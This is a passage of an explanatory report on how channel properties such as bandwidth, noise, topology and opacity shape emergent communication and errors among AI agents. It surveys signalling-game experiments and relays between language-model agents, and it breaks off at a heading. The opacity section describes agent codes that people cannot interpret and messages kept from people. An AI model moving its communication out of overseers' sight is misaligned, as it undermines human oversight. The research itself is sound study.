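# How communication channels between AI agents shape the behaviour that emerges

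## What is a communication channel between AI agents, and what can be set about it?

AI agents are programs that choose and carry out actions to pursue a goal, and many now work in groups. As they exchange messages, they develop codes, conventions, divisions of labour and shared errors that nobody wrote into them. These arise partly from the agents themselves and the instructions people give them, and partly from the medium that carries the messages: how much fits into a message, what it costs to send, who receives it, how long it lasts and whether people can read it. Engineers can change all these properties of the medium without changing the agents.

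### The agents

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an AI agent as a system that performs complex tasks adaptively, uses tools and interacts with its environment to pursue goals "with little to no human oversight". Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model works in tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word, and picks each one from a fixed vocabulary. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens included when the model produces output. The context window is the maximum size of this set. A written message therefore influences the model only while it is in the context. Once it drops out, the agent has to retrieve it to use it again.

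An older line of research uses smaller networks that start with no language. They learn by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions, receives a numerical reward when it succeeds, and becomes more likely to repeat rewarded actions. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes the standard test, the referential game. A sender sees two pictures, one marked as the target, and sends a symbol to a receiver. The receiver sees the same two pictures in random order and picks one. Both earn a reward if the receiver picks the target. The symbols mean nothing at the start, so any meaning they acquire comes from playing the game. Researchers call the result emergent communication.

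### Kinds of channel

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, called the channel "merely the medium used to transmit the signal from transmitter to receiver", such as wires, radio frequencies or beams of light. Some authors use the term more narrowly for AI agents. *MESA* (2026), a study of security in multi-agent systems, uses it for a one-way link from one agent to another. The wider sense is more useful in this report, so a channel here is any medium through which what one agent does or writes can reach another, including a file that one agent leaves in a folder and another happens to open.

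The most familiar kind is the direct message, which goes from a sender to receivers chosen by the sender or the surrounding software. With a shared store, the writer need not know who will read. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) includes both in one memory system for teams of language models. In its "local" setting, each agent keeps a private memory and must send messages to share information. In its "shared" setting, all agents read and write one central memory. A hybrid setting keeps records of particular experiences private but shares the procedures the team has learned. Shared stores can grow very large. According to *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), Moltbook, a public message board for AI agents that opened in January 2026, gathered over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents in eight months, though people dispute how many of the accounts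 are really agents acting alone.

Agents can also communicate without words. A language model computes long lists of numbers before it produces a token, and an engineer with access to the internals of both models can feed one model's numbers directly into the other. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys eighteen such methods. Most of them pass one of three things: embeddings (the numbers that represent a token at the model's input), hidden states (the output of one of its layers) or the KV cache (the stored keys and values that the model uses to attend to earlier text).

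Lazaridou and Baroni point out that when agents pass numbers during training, the signal that corrects the receiver's errors can flow back through the link and correct the sender too, so the two agents amount to a single large network. A channel of discrete symbols blocks that flow. Each agent then learns only from the reward and must treat the other as part of its surroundings, much as people do.

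### What a designer can set

Bandwidth is the most information a channel can carry, per message or per unit of time. How it is measured depends on the channel. In *Bridging Blind Spots With Words* (Chaudhuri and Ghosh, 2026), several copies of a vision-language model each received a different picture of one scene and described it to a listener that received no picture. Each description could have at most 60 words. In *SANEmerg* (2026), the agents learn their own messages, and the limit is on the number of dimensions in each message. The total information carried also depends on the number of rounds, since four exchanges under the same cap can carry twice as much as two.

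Friction is whatever makes sending, reading or keeping a message costly, slow or limited. Text has some friction built in, because the sender must generate every token and the receiver must process it again. Liu puts this overhead at roughly twice what it takes to generate the message. Friction is easy to confuse with limited bandwidth because both tend to shorten messages. A free channel with a 16-word limit has little bandwidth but almost no friction, while a channel that accepts 10,000 tokens and charges for each has plenty of bandwidth and a lot of friction. An agent with something urgent to report can pay to send a long message on the second channel but cannot send one at all on the first. One of Chaudhuri and Ghosh's designs, in which agents compete for shares of a word budget, is near the border between friction and limited bandwidth.

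Noise is unwanted alteration. Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) note in *Emergent Language*, a review of 181 publications, that noise can affect either the message or an agent's perception of its environment. It can corrupt a message even when sending carries no penalty and delivery is instant. The sender can protect the message by repeating it, which uses up bandwidth.

Persistence is how long a message stays available after an agent sends it. It can reverse the effect of other settings. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), language-model agents had to agree on a code, some with a lasting notebook and others with only a rolling window of recent play. Spare channel capacity helped the agents with notebooks, but those without them did worse once the space of possible codes became too large for the window. However, some agents used their notebooks to revise mappings that already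 worked.

Topology is the pattern of who can exchange messages with whom. *Topology Matters* (2025) compares six topologies: a chain, a circle, a star in which all traffic passes through a hub, a star whose outer agents also form a ring, a tree, and a complete network that links every pair. Connecting ten agents takes 9 links in a chain and 45 in a complete network. *MESA* cautions that a declared topology fixes which exchanges are possible, but the routing of messages during a task determines which of them affect the result.

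Topology seems to be associated with particular kinds of failure. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, sorted 851 logs of multi-agent runs by topology and type of error, and found that the two were clearly related. Pipelines tended to lose facts between stages. In shared message pools, later readers reinterpreted what earlier writers had meant without saying so. The logs came from different software frameworks, which could have produced the pattern, so the researchers also built all four of their topologies in one framework and report that the associations stayed qualitatively the same.

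Opacity is the degree to which people cannot tell what a message means to the agents that use it. It differs from secrecy, which keeps people from obtaining a message or, with encryption, from reading it without a key. A private note in plain English is secret, but anyone who finds it can understand it. The codes that emerge in referential games are opaque even though researchers have every message and every number inside both networks. As Lazaridou and Baroni describe, researchers often cannot tell where one "word" ends and the next begins.

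Guessing from context what agents' symbols mean does not help much, even when nobody has hidden the meaning. In one experiment that Lazaridou and Baroni recount, two networks learned to signal about photographs of some 500 kinds of object. Their symbols probably carried comparisons of shallow visual features, though a natural reading was that they named the kinds of object. When Diane Bouchacourt and Baroni gave the trained pair patches of random visual noise instead of photographs, the pair succeeded almost as well.

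A diversity requirement is a rule that participants, or those who endorse a message, must differ from one another in a stated way. For example, a message board could display a post only after agents built on two different models have approved it. The rule applies to the agents, so varied messages are not evidence that it is met. Chaudhuri and Ghosh's speakers sent different descriptions because each received a different picture, yet all of them ran on the same model. If that model misjudges distances, its copies will tend to make the same mistake and confirm it to one another in different words. Agreement between two separately trained models is stronger evidence that an answer is correct, even if they word it identically.

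### How much a message can hold

Bandwidth has an exact upper limit when messages consist of discrete symbols. With a vocabulary of V symbols there are V choices for the first position, V for the second, and so on, which gives V^L different messages of length L. Singling out one of N possibilities takes log2(N) bits, a bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question. A message therefore carries at most

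log2(V^L) = L × log2(V) bits.

With a vocabulary of V = 50,000 tokens, a plausible size for a language model, one token carries at most 15.6 bits and a 200-token message at most about 3,100. Letting the sender stop early adds almost nothing to this limit. The limit assumes that only the symbols matter, but an agent can also convey something by when it writes, to whom, or by staying silent. The limit also doesn't apply to internal states, which can hold far more raw data than a token.

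Real messages carry much less information than the limit allows, because most sequences of tokens are not sentences and most sentences would not be useful to send. Having more capacity than a task needs does not guarantee success. If each word counts as one token, Chaudhuri and Ghosh's 60-word descriptions could hold up to about 940 bits each, while picking one of four answers takes 2 bits. The listener still usually did worse than a single model that received all the pictures, although the loss was under four percentage points in nine of ten comparisons. A likely reason is that no speaker received the answer options or the other speakers' messages, so none could tell which details would matter.

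### From channel to behaviour

A channel affects behaviour most directly through what it lets agents express. In an experiment by Satwik Kottur and colleagues that Lazaridou and Baroni review, networks had to communicate about objects with attributes such as colour and shape. The networks developed a code with separate symbols for attributes, such as one for blue and another for round, only when the researchers made the set of symbols very small and also removed one agent's memory. With looser limits, the agents still solved the task, but their codes didn't separate the attributes as neatly. A wide channel allows a systematic code but gives agents no reason to adopt one. In the game with two photographs, for example, two symbols could be enough for success, one meaning "the left one is brighter" and the other "the right one is brighter".

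A channel also affects what training rewards. In human languages the most frequent words tend to be short. Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues, in another study that Lazaridou and Baroni cover, found the opposite in trained networks, which gave their longest messages to the most frequent inputs. Long messages are easier for a receiver to tell apart, and the sender faced no penalty for length, so training favoured long messages. Penalising each symbol changes that incentive.

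How a team divides its reward matters for the same reason. If all speakers receive the same score whenever the listener answers correctly, training strengthens a useless message as much as the one that contained the answer. Chaudhuri and Ghosh tried two corrections. One adds credit based on the difference between the listener's score with a speaker's message and its score without it. The other compares the message with alternatives from the same speaker. All of this assumes that the models are being trained. When their weights stay fixed, as in most deployed teams, agents can adapt during a run only through what enters their contexts.

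That leaves copying, which needs no training. An agent reads a phrase, a trick or a false claim, adopts it and posts it again for others. Suppose that every copy reaches the same number of readers and that each reader independently adopts and reposts it with the same probability. Then

readers × chance that a reader adopts and reposts = new copies per message.

R is the number of readers multiplied by the chance that each one copies the post. With 20 readers and a 10% chance, R is 2, and the expected number of new copies doubles each round, from 2 in the first to 1,024 in the tenth. With 5 readers and the same chance, R is 0.5, and a post leads on average to one further copy in total before the pattern dies out. The expected number of new copies grows from round to round only if R is above 1. Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic for infections.

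Several channel properties affect R. Topology directly sets the number of readers. Shorter persistence lowers that number, because a post that disappears within an hour might reach 5 agents instead of 20. Friction makes reposting less likely, and a diversity requirement can too, if an agent unlike the copy's author must approve it. None of these settings depends on what the message is about. A modest change to one can have a large effect when R is near the threshold, but very little otherwise.

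The model is crude. R is an average, so a pattern can still die out by chance. Even at R = 2, about 18% of patterns do, most of them in the first round, when all 20 readers happen to ignore the message. The model also makes the stronger assumption that readers decide independently. If the 20 readers are copies of one model with similar contexts, they may all adopt a message or all ignore it. A 10% chance of adoption then means that no reader adopts nine messages in ten and all 20 adopt the tenth, though the average is still 2.

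In a small group, a post also runs out of new readers because the same agents see it repeatedly, and growth stops when everyone has adopted it. Repetition may change the odds that an agent adopts a pattern. For example, an agent has more reason to follow a convention once many others do. Patterns change as agents copy them, as the shared message pools in the failure logs illustrate. Patterns also compete, and a model of one pattern at a time cannot represent several surviving together. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), language-model agents with longer memories ended up with more coexisting conventions.

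### Specifying content or setting the channel

Developers usually influence what agents communicate by specifying the content. They write an instruction ("report only what you have checked"), prescribe a form for every message, or install a filter that removes forbidden material. All of these methods require someone to foresee what should or should not appear, and a filter must also recognise forbidden material when it appears. Developers can avoid both requirements by changing the channel instead. A limit on message length or a cut in the number of readers applies to messages nobody anticipated, including ones nobody can interpret. But these settings don't distinguish useful messages from useless ones, so a cap of 16 words shortens a warning as readily as idle chatter. Whether they can steer behaviour reliably needs to be tested.

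Chaudhuri and Ghosh's experiments show how to separate the two approaches. Some of their 27 designs change only the channel, having agents talk in a chain, a ring or a full network, for two or four rounds, with word limits of 16, 32 or 128. Others prescribe content through a fixed template, assigned roles (one agent reports objects, another geometry, another counts) or a requirement that every claim include a confidence level and evidence. Varying the channel while holding the content rules fixed lets a researcher attribute an effect to the channel.

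In practice, a channel's properties can be hard to separate from the agents' instructions. A word limit enforced by software is a property of the channel, but the same limit in a prompt is an instruction, which an agent may ignore. Experiments can also change both at once. In *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026), language-model agents drew together on a shared canvas, and at first each tended to defend its own shapes. The researchers then required each agent to describe the emerging picture within a word budget or, if it could not, copy a neighbour's pixels. The drawings quickly became simpler and more alike, which the researchers attribute to the limit on description. But an instruction to copy a neighbour would make the drawings more alike under any budget. Separating the two effects would take one run with only the budget and another with only the copying rule.

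## Does a narrow channel make agents invent a more systematic language?

Agents that start without a language cannot follow an instruction to be brief, so they offer a cleaner test of what a narrow channel does by itself. Researchers have run this test since the mid-2010s, often hoping that a tight limit would push agents towards a code that, like human language, combines a modest number of words to describe new things. A tight limit does rule out some unsystematic codes, but it can also rule out systematic ones, and agents often fail to find a good code even when the channel has room for one.

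### How agents learn a code

The usual test is a signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. One player knows something that another player needs in order to act. The referential game with two photographs is a small example. In a larger one, the sender sees a single object, such as a red circle, and the receiver has to pick that object out of sixteen. A round goes like this:

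1. The sender network turns the object into a list of numbers, and from these it computes a probability for every symbol in its vocabulary.
2. The sender draws a symbol according to those probabilities. If messages are longer, it draws further symbols in the same way.
3. The receiver network reads the message, computes a probability for each of the sixteen objects and picks one.
4. Both networks receive the same reward if the pick is right, and the training algorithm adjusts them accordingly.

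At the start, the receiver is right about one time in sixteen. Suppose the sender happens to send symbol 7 for the red circle and the receiver picks the red circle. Training makes both choices slightly more likely, so the same success is more likely to happen again. After many thousands of rounds, 7 means "red circle". The choice of 7 is arbitrary, and a second run from a different random start will usually settle on another symbol.

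Learning from the reward alone is slow, so many researchers let the sender transmit a blend of symbols during training. A blend is a list of numbers, so corrections can flow back through it. A setting called the temperature controls how close the blend is to a single symbol. After training, the sender uses only single symbols.

### Sixteen names or eight words

Take four colours and four shapes, which make sixteen objects. One code gives each object its own unrelated symbol. Another uses two-word messages, with four words for colour in the first position and four words for shape in the second. Their capacity is the same:

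log2(16) = 4 bits

2 × log2(4) = 4 bits

Both codes succeed every time if the agents have trained on all sixteen objects. But suppose they train on only twelve, which include every colour and shape but not the blue star. In the first code, four symbols have no agreed meaning, and the receiver can't tell which one stands for the blue star. In the second, the agents already have a word for blue and a word for star, so they can name the blue star at the first attempt. The second code is compositional, which means that the meaning of a message comes from the meanings of its parts. It also takes less memory, because the agents learn eight words instead of sixteen names.

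The channel itself does not favour a systematic code, in which each position in the message describes one attribute and each word stands for one value. The sixteen two-word messages can be assigned to the sixteen objects in 16! ways, about 21 trillion, and all of them work equally well on familiar objects. Only 2 × 4! × 4! = 1,152 of these assignments are systematic, or about one in 18 billion. If agents arrive at such codes more often than they would by chance, the cause must lie in the networks, the training or some further restriction.

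Researchers often measure how systematic a code is by its topographic similarity, the extent to which similar objects have similar messages. For every pair of objects, they compute the distance between the objects and the distance between their messages. They then rank each set of distances and correlate the ranks:

ρ = cov(R_object, R_message) / (sd(R_object) × sd(R_message))

Here R_object and R_message are the ranks of the two distances for each pair, cov is the covariance and sd is the standard deviation. The example has 120 pairs of objects, of which 48 differ in one attribute and 72 in both. If the distance between two messages is the number of positions where they differ, the colour-and-shape code has a ρ of 1. Swapping the messages for the red circle and the blue square lowers ρ to 0.72. Random assignments average 0. If each of the sixteen objects has its own single symbol, ρ is undefined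 because any two messages are equally far apart.

The score depends on how distance is measured. For example, a code that put the colour word first for some objects and second for others could be regular, but counting differences position by position would make it look irregular. Testing agents on unseen combinations of features is more direct, because it shows whether the receiver can use the parts of a message separately.

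### Noise and the origin of distinct symbols

Agents need distinct words before they can combine them. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) showed how restricting the channel can produce distinct words. One task was a riddle in which prisoners enter a room one at a time, in random order, and can communicate only by leaving a light bulb on or off. They all go free if one correctly announces that everyone has visited, but a wrong announcement is fatal.

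The bulb is a one-bit channel, but during training the agents passed real numbers to each other. The software rounded each number to "on" or "off" only after training. The numbers clustered in the middle of the range when the researchers added no noise, but split into two groups when they added it.

The split follows from the shape of the channel. Each number passed through a curve that squeezed it into the range from 0 to 1 before it reached the receiver. The curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends, so noise distorts middling messages far more than extreme ones. Above a certain noise level, a receiver could reliably distinguish only two values, so each message carried one bit even though it was nominally a real number.

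In another task, two agents had to tell each other which handwritten digit they saw, sending one bit per step. Distinguishing ten digits takes four bits. When the game was so short that only one bit could pass, and the noise was mild, the tight limit led the networks to pack extra information into values between 0 and 1 during training, which the channel was not supposed to carry. Rounding the messages to bits after training destroyed that information, and the score fell to about 0.7 of its training level. When four bits were available, rounding did not lower the score.

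### Fewer words and less memory

Distinct symbols can still form a list of arbitrary names. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent this by narrowing the channel in stages. They used 64 objects, each with a colour, a shape and a style, and each attribute had four possible values. The questioner knew which two attributes it had to report, but only the answerer could see the object. The agents had two rounds, each with a one-word question and a one-word answer. They trained on 80% of the objects and were tested on the rest.

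With 64 words each, the agents did almost perfectly in training, but their success rate on unseen objects was 25.6%. The answerer mostly ignored the questions and used a pair of arbitrary symbols to name the whole object. It also had synonyms, such as "14, 31" and "40, 1" for the filled red triangle.

The researchers then allowed three question words and twelve answer words, one for each attribute and one for each value. The questioner used each word for a pair of attributes instead of a single one, so its first word conveyed the whole task. The answerer replied with two words, and the meaning of each depended on the other and on the task. Two words from a vocabulary of twelve make 144 combinations, nine times as many as the agents needed, because each task has only sixteen possible answers.

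The systematic code mentioned earlier appeared only in the last stage, when the answerer had four words and no memory of the previous round. One question word asked for colour, another for shape and the third for style, and the same answer to the colour question meant blue in either round. The agents still made mistakes on some unseen objects, but their wrong answers to the colour question still named colours.

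The result doesn't show that a small vocabulary is enough, because the researchers cut the vocabulary and removed the answerer's memory together. A small vocabulary alone probably isn't enough. Two replies from four words give sixteen combinations, and an answerer with a memory could match these to the sixteen possible solutions to a task in any of 16! ways. Without a memory, it can respond only to the current question. If the questioner uses a fixed pair of question words for each task, every question word has to serve two tasks, such as colour with shape and colour with style. With only four replies available, the answerer can serve both tasks perfectly only by giving the attribute they share, so the two restrictions together rule out any other perfect code.

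*Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission* (2019) used the same game to test a different pressure, the need for new agents to learn an existing code.

### A channel can be too narrow for a systematic code

Four values per attribute fit exactly into two bits. Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2020) point out in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning* that when the values don't fill their bits, a compositional code can need more bandwidth than arbitrary names. Five shapes and five colours make 25 objects. Arbitrary names for them fit into 5 bits, but a code with separate bits for shape and colour needs 3 for each, or 6 in total, so a shortage of bandwidth favours the arbitrary names. The compositional code has only 10 entries to remember, against 25, so a shortage of memory favours it instead.

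The experiment used a million objects, each described by six attributes with ten possible values. Giving every object its own arbitrary name takes 20 bits, while a code that reserves separate bits for each attribute takes 24, four per attribute. The researchers varied the message length from 19 to 25 bits and the network size from about 72,000 to 1.5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), with ten training runs for each combination of length and size. They kept certain pairs of attribute values out of the training set to test whether the agents could handle new combinations.

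To measure how compositional a code was, they asked how much remained unknown about each attribute once the receiver had read the bits assigned to it:

residual entropy = average over attributes of H(C | z) / H(C)

H(C) is the entropy of an attribute C, the average number of bits needed to identify its value. H(C | z) is the entropy that remains after reading z, the group of message bits assigned to C. The researchers use the division of bits into groups that gives the lowest score. A score of 0 means every attribute has its own bits, and 1 means no such division gives the receiver any information about the attributes.

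No network solved the task with 19 or 20 bits. Solving it with 19 is mathematically impossible. Solving it with 20 is barely possible, and the researchers attributed the failure there to the difficulty of training. Above 20 bits, larger networks needed fewer bits than smaller ones, but those that succeeded with fewer than 24 used codes that were not fully compositional. At 24 bits some networks reached a residual entropy of zero, so for these agents a wider channel made a fully systematic code possible.

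Resnick and colleagues had also expected an upper limit on network size, above which networks would memorise the training objects rather than develop a systematic language. Most large networks coped well with new combinations, but in one run, a network with 971,400 parameters and 24 bits got every training object right and every validation object wrong. The researchers suggest that even their largest networks may have been too small to memorise so many objects, or that this kind of network tends towards compositional codes anyway.

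That missing upper limit is on the number of parameters, not bits. The widest channel had only one bit more than a compositional code requires, so the experiment provides little evidence about channels with many spare bits, like the one in which Kottur and colleagues saw agents use arbitrary names.

### How much of the channel agents use

A wide channel doesn't necessarily lead to messages that carry a lot. In *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019), the sender saw an eight-bit number and sent one symbol out of 1,024, enough for ten bits. The receiver already knew k of the eight bits and had to output the whole number. The entropy of the messages, H(m), must then satisfy

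8 ≥ H(m) ≥ 8 − k.

The sender could describe the entire number or only the part that the receiver lacked. When the receiver lacked at least one bit, successful pairs of agents used messages that carried close to the minimum information needed. For instance, if the receiver lacked four bits, the messages carried only a little more than four, even though the sender saw all eight and could send up to ten.

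The same thing happened with images of two handwritten digits, which the receiver had to sort into anything from 2 to 100 classes. The messages carried about as much information as the class label. The sender probably did the sorting itself and sent the result, instead of describing the digits.

When the agents' messages carried more information than the task required at the start of training, the amount fell towards the minimum, which suggests the agents were not simply failing to discover richer codes. When the messages started with less than the task required, the amount rose. Training with blends closer to pure symbols reduced the amount of information further. There was no penalty on message length.

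In one apparent exception, the messages still carried considerable information even though the receiver already knew the whole number. The receiver was ignoring the messages, so there was no pressure on the sender to send less information. Kharitonov and colleagues tested this by shuffling the messages so that they no longer matched the numbers, and the receiver did just as well.

These results describe only the runs that succeeded. With the eight-bit numbers, about a fifth of the runs trained purely on reward succeeded, as did more than half of those trained by the other two methods. The messages were also single symbols, which have no parts to combine. Still, the finding limits what one can expect from bandwidth, because a code that covers every attribute needs a task in which every attribute matters. If a receiver only has to tell warm colours from cool ones, agents have no use for words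 for shapes, however wide or narrow the channel.

### Small messages and small agents

Shrinking an agent's messages can also impair the agent's own decisions. In many systems, a network uses the same list of numbers to choose its actions and to inform its partners. Cutting that list from 64 numbers to 4 limits both the information the agent can send and the information it can act on, and either limit could cause a drop in performance.

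Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, separate the two with a design called SLIM. An agent's full representation of what it observes goes straight to the part that chooses actions. A separate module compresses that representation into a message. To compare systems fairly, the researchers give each the same budget β:

σ × k × d ≤ β

Here σ is the share of the population that an agent transmits to, k is the number of rounds per time step, and d is the number of values in a message. An agent that transmits to half of the other agents instead of all of them can send messages twice as long within the same budget.

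The team lowered the budget β from 64 to 1 in tasks such as hunting on a grid and crossing a junction without seeing other cars, with four training runs per setting. SLIM performed almost as well with smaller budgets, apart from a small drop at the junction. Systems that used one representation for both purposes generally did much worse as the budget shrank. Part of the damage that small messages seem to do may therefore come from shrinking the agents themselves.

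The separation probably doesn't explain the whole difference. TarMAC, an older system, also has a separate path for messages, yet it too deteriorated in most tasks. Its messages arrive one time step late, which may be part of the reason. SLIM also matched or beat every rival at the widest budget, where message size was hardly a constraint, so it has other advantages.

A budget of 1 is also less severe than it sounds, because each value is a floating-point number. At the common 32-bit precision, one such number has more raw capacity than the widest channel Resnick and colleagues tested. *SANEmerg* limits both the number of dimensions and how much information a message may contain about what the sender observes. Canesse and colleagues did not examine whether the messages were compositional.

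### Having room for a code and finding one

Agents may fail to develop a useful code because the channel is too small, or because training never finds a code that would fit. Finding one is hard because the sender and the receiver must change together. Foerster and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which each of two agents sees a secret bit and the second must choose an action that suits both bits. Until the second agent reacts to messages, the reward is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the first agent sends. The first agent therefore learns nothing about which message to send, and the second has no reason to react to messages that mean nothing. In the riddle with four prisoners, agents that learned separately from reward alone did no better than agents that could not communicate.

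In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) tested whether agents fail to communicate because the channel has too little capacity or because they don't discover a code that uses it. In their simulations, one robot sees a target with four possible values and another must act on it. The sender can use four symbols, or two bits, per decision. In one condition, the researchers assigned one symbol to each target, and only the receiver had to learn. In the other, the agents also had to develop the code. Both conditions used two bits, so success with the researchers' code would show that two bits were enough.

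They used three pairs of robots and ran each condition 25 times. The table gives the average success rates.

| Robots | Engineered code | Learned code | No messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial observer and ground vehicle | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.000 |
| Two arms holding a bar | 0.936 | 0.562 | 0.494 |
| Two humanoids carrying a box by fixed handles | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The humanoids didn't need messages, because each could feel through the box where the other was going. The ground vehicle did need them, and a learned code worked almost as well as the engineered one. The vehicle's success rate of zero without messages exaggerates their benefit, because it simply learned to stand still. A scripted vehicle that guessed a direction succeeded 24% of the time. With the two arms, results with the learned code were statistically indistinguishable from results without messages. Some runs mostly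 succeeded and others mostly failed, which the averages don't show. In the middle half of the runs, the average was 1.000 with the engineered code and 0.482 with the learned one.

Several controls support the comparison. The researchers counted the bits each channel allowed, not the bits the agents used, so a sender that got stuck on one symbol wasn't counted as efficient. They prevented the second arm from sensing the bar's position and movement, because otherwise it could have followed the bar without messages. They also tried other ways to learn a code. The better of two alternatives reached 0.691, which beat silence but fell well short of the engineered code. Changing how the training assigned credit for success gave 0.531 over fewer runs.

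In the most informative control, the learning sender had a partner that had already learned to use messages. Chauhan and Bera took the networks from a finished run with the engineered code, let the sender invent its own symbols, and trained the networks further. Success rose to 0.857. The agents could therefore develop and keep a workable code in this channel, so the most likely obstacle is finding one from scratch.

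It is less clear how much of the gain came from the trained listener, because the networks also kept their skill at moving the bar and had twice as much training in total. A lack of motor skill alone can't explain why the unaided agents did worse, since the agents with the engineered code also started without it and learned it in the normal time. But learning to move, speak and listen all at once may be harder than learning each separately. Starting with networks that could move the bar but had never received a message would help separate the effect of the trained listener from that of motor skill.

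Longer training might also change the result. All the runs stopped at 15 million steps, and one channel that looked like a failure, with a success rate of 0.38, reached 0.98 by 13 million steps. The runs also used only one family of learning algorithms. Because the message was a single symbol with four possible values, the experiment tests whether agents find a code at all, which has to happen before we can ask how systematic the code is.

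Even the codes that worked were specific to the agents that made them. The aerial observers and ground vehicles succeeded 98% of the time with the partner they had trained with, but when Chauhan and Bera paired a sender from one run with a receiver from another, success fell to 14%. Although there are only 24 ways to match two sets of four symbols, the best translation they could construct between runs left at least 77% of the gap unclosed. The symbols carried some information about where the target was and about as much about which way the vehicle should steer, rather than simply naming the four targets, and each pair of agents had learned its own mixture.

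## How much should language-model agents say to each other?

Language models already share a language, so a team of them can communicate without first developing a code. Bandwidth still matters because a message usually holds far less than the sender's context. The sender must choose what to leave out, often without information about what the reader will need. Sending everything avoids that choice but fills the reader's context with material that may distract it.

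### What a relay can lose

Suppose one agent works through a task in a single growing context, while a team splits the same work into consecutive stretches, each handled by a different worker running the same model. If each worker passes on its whole context, the next can continue exactly where it stopped, so the team can reproduce anything the single agent would have done. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove this in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* and conclude that any difference between such a team and a single agent following the same plan must come from limits on the relays, the messages workers pass along the chain.

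The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, sets a limit on what a relay can deliver. Let X be a fact, Y what the first agent has read about it, and Z a message that the agent writes from Y. If the second agent's only source on X is Z, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

I(X; Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Rewording, summarising or thinking about Y cannot add information about X.

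For example, a meeting may start at any of eight equally likely hours, four of them in the morning. The first agent reads the exact hour in an email, which gives it 3 bits of information, but tells the second agent only that the meeting is in the morning, which is 1 bit. The second agent has to book a taxi and will pick the right hour one time in four, however long it reasons.

Random errors also accumulate along a chain. If each relay has a 10% chance of reversing a yes-or-no answer, the answer is right 90% of the time after one relay, 82% after two and about 76% after three. The information it carries about the original answer falls from 1 bit to 0.53, 0.32 and 0.20 bits over the same three relays.

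The limit disappears if the second agent can open the email itself. The inequality also concerns only the information an agent has, but an agent may overlook the hour if it appears deep in a long context. Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela use the inequality to argue that a team cannot beat a single agent with the same number of thinking tokens. *PACE* (2026), however, points out that their argument also requires the single agent to reason as well in a long context as in a short one. If the agent reasons worse in a long context, or if the task calls for separate contexts or parallel tools, a team can do better.

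A longer message does not repair every kind of loss. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) divides the total loss into three non-negative parts: loss from information the sender leaves out, information the receiver fails to take in, and information the receiver takes in but does not act on. Engineers can separate the first part from the other two by giving two receivers the same message. Any difference between the receivers' results must then arise after the sender has written the message.

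### When a shorter message helps

Yu and colleagues weigh the loss against the benefit of a less cluttered context. Let M be one worker's context, m the relay it writes, X the next worker's subtask and Y what that worker has to find out. The useful information lost is

Δ = I(M; Y | X) − I(m; Y | X),

and the gain from using the relay instead of the full context is

G = H(M | m) − β × Δ.

H(M | m) is the amount of context that the relay omits, and a larger value raises G. β is the penalty for each useful bit lost. Yu and colleagues assume it is higher for stronger models, which cope better with clutter and make better use of detail. Suppose a context holds 1,000 bits, of which the next worker needs 20. A relay of 100 bits that keeps 15 of those 20 omits 900 bits and loses 5 useful ones, so G is 900 − 5β, which is positive if β is below 180. If the relay keeps all 20, G is positive for any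 model.

But nobody has measured β, so the formula can fit many different results. A relay cannot lose more useful bits than it omits, so G is never negative when β is 1 or less. If β is large enough, any loss of useful information can outweigh the benefit. The overall pattern can still be tested. Short relays should help where a few details suffice, help stronger models less, and hurt where later work depends on many exact details.

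To test it, Yu and colleagues used a planner that divides each task into subtasks. In one condition, a single agent did all the subtasks and could see everything. In the other, separate workers received only their own subtask and the relay from the previous worker. Both conditions had the same maximum number of steps. The table gives the team's score minus the single agent's, with each scored from 0 to 1. The researchers expected short relays to suffice for the first three rows.

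| Task | Qwen2.5-7B (weakest) | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B (strongest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores in a text world | +0.194 | +0.157 | +0.023 |
| Collecting facts into a table | +0.079 | +0.063 | +0.028 |
| Travel plans, common-sense checks | +0.011 | +0.183 | +0.028 |
| Online shopping | +0.080 | +0.086 | −0.003 |
| Travel plans, hard constraints | +0.017 | +0.161 | −0.233 |
| Office work across several programs | −0.005 | −0.086 | −0.014 |

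The first three rows fit the prediction well, since all nine differences are positive and the strongest model mostly gains least. The other rows fit less well. On office work, GPT-4o-mini lost most, whereas the prediction was for the strongest model to lose most, and the loss of 0.005 is about one task in 210. The only large reversal is on the hard constraints for travel, such as a total budget, which depend on the whole plan. A relay can contain everything the next worker needs but omit something a later worker needs. For instance, the worker choosing a hotel needs the arrival date, but the worker checking the budget also needs the air fare.

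The comparison also overstates the benefit of teams, because the single agent had to follow the planner's subtasks, which often lowered its score. On household chores, the strongest model scored 0.903 when it planned for itself and 0.895 as a team. On shopping, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.353 when it planned for itself and 0.303 as a team, even though the table shows a gain of 0.086 for the team.

Yu and colleagues sorted tasks into the two groups by judgement, so they also tested the effect of lost information directly by deleting useful details from the relays. When they removed an object's location and state on the household chores, success fell by only 0.015 for the two weaker models and by 0.052 for the strongest, probably because the second worker could search the rooms itself, much as the agent booking the taxi could open the email.

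### When messages save time

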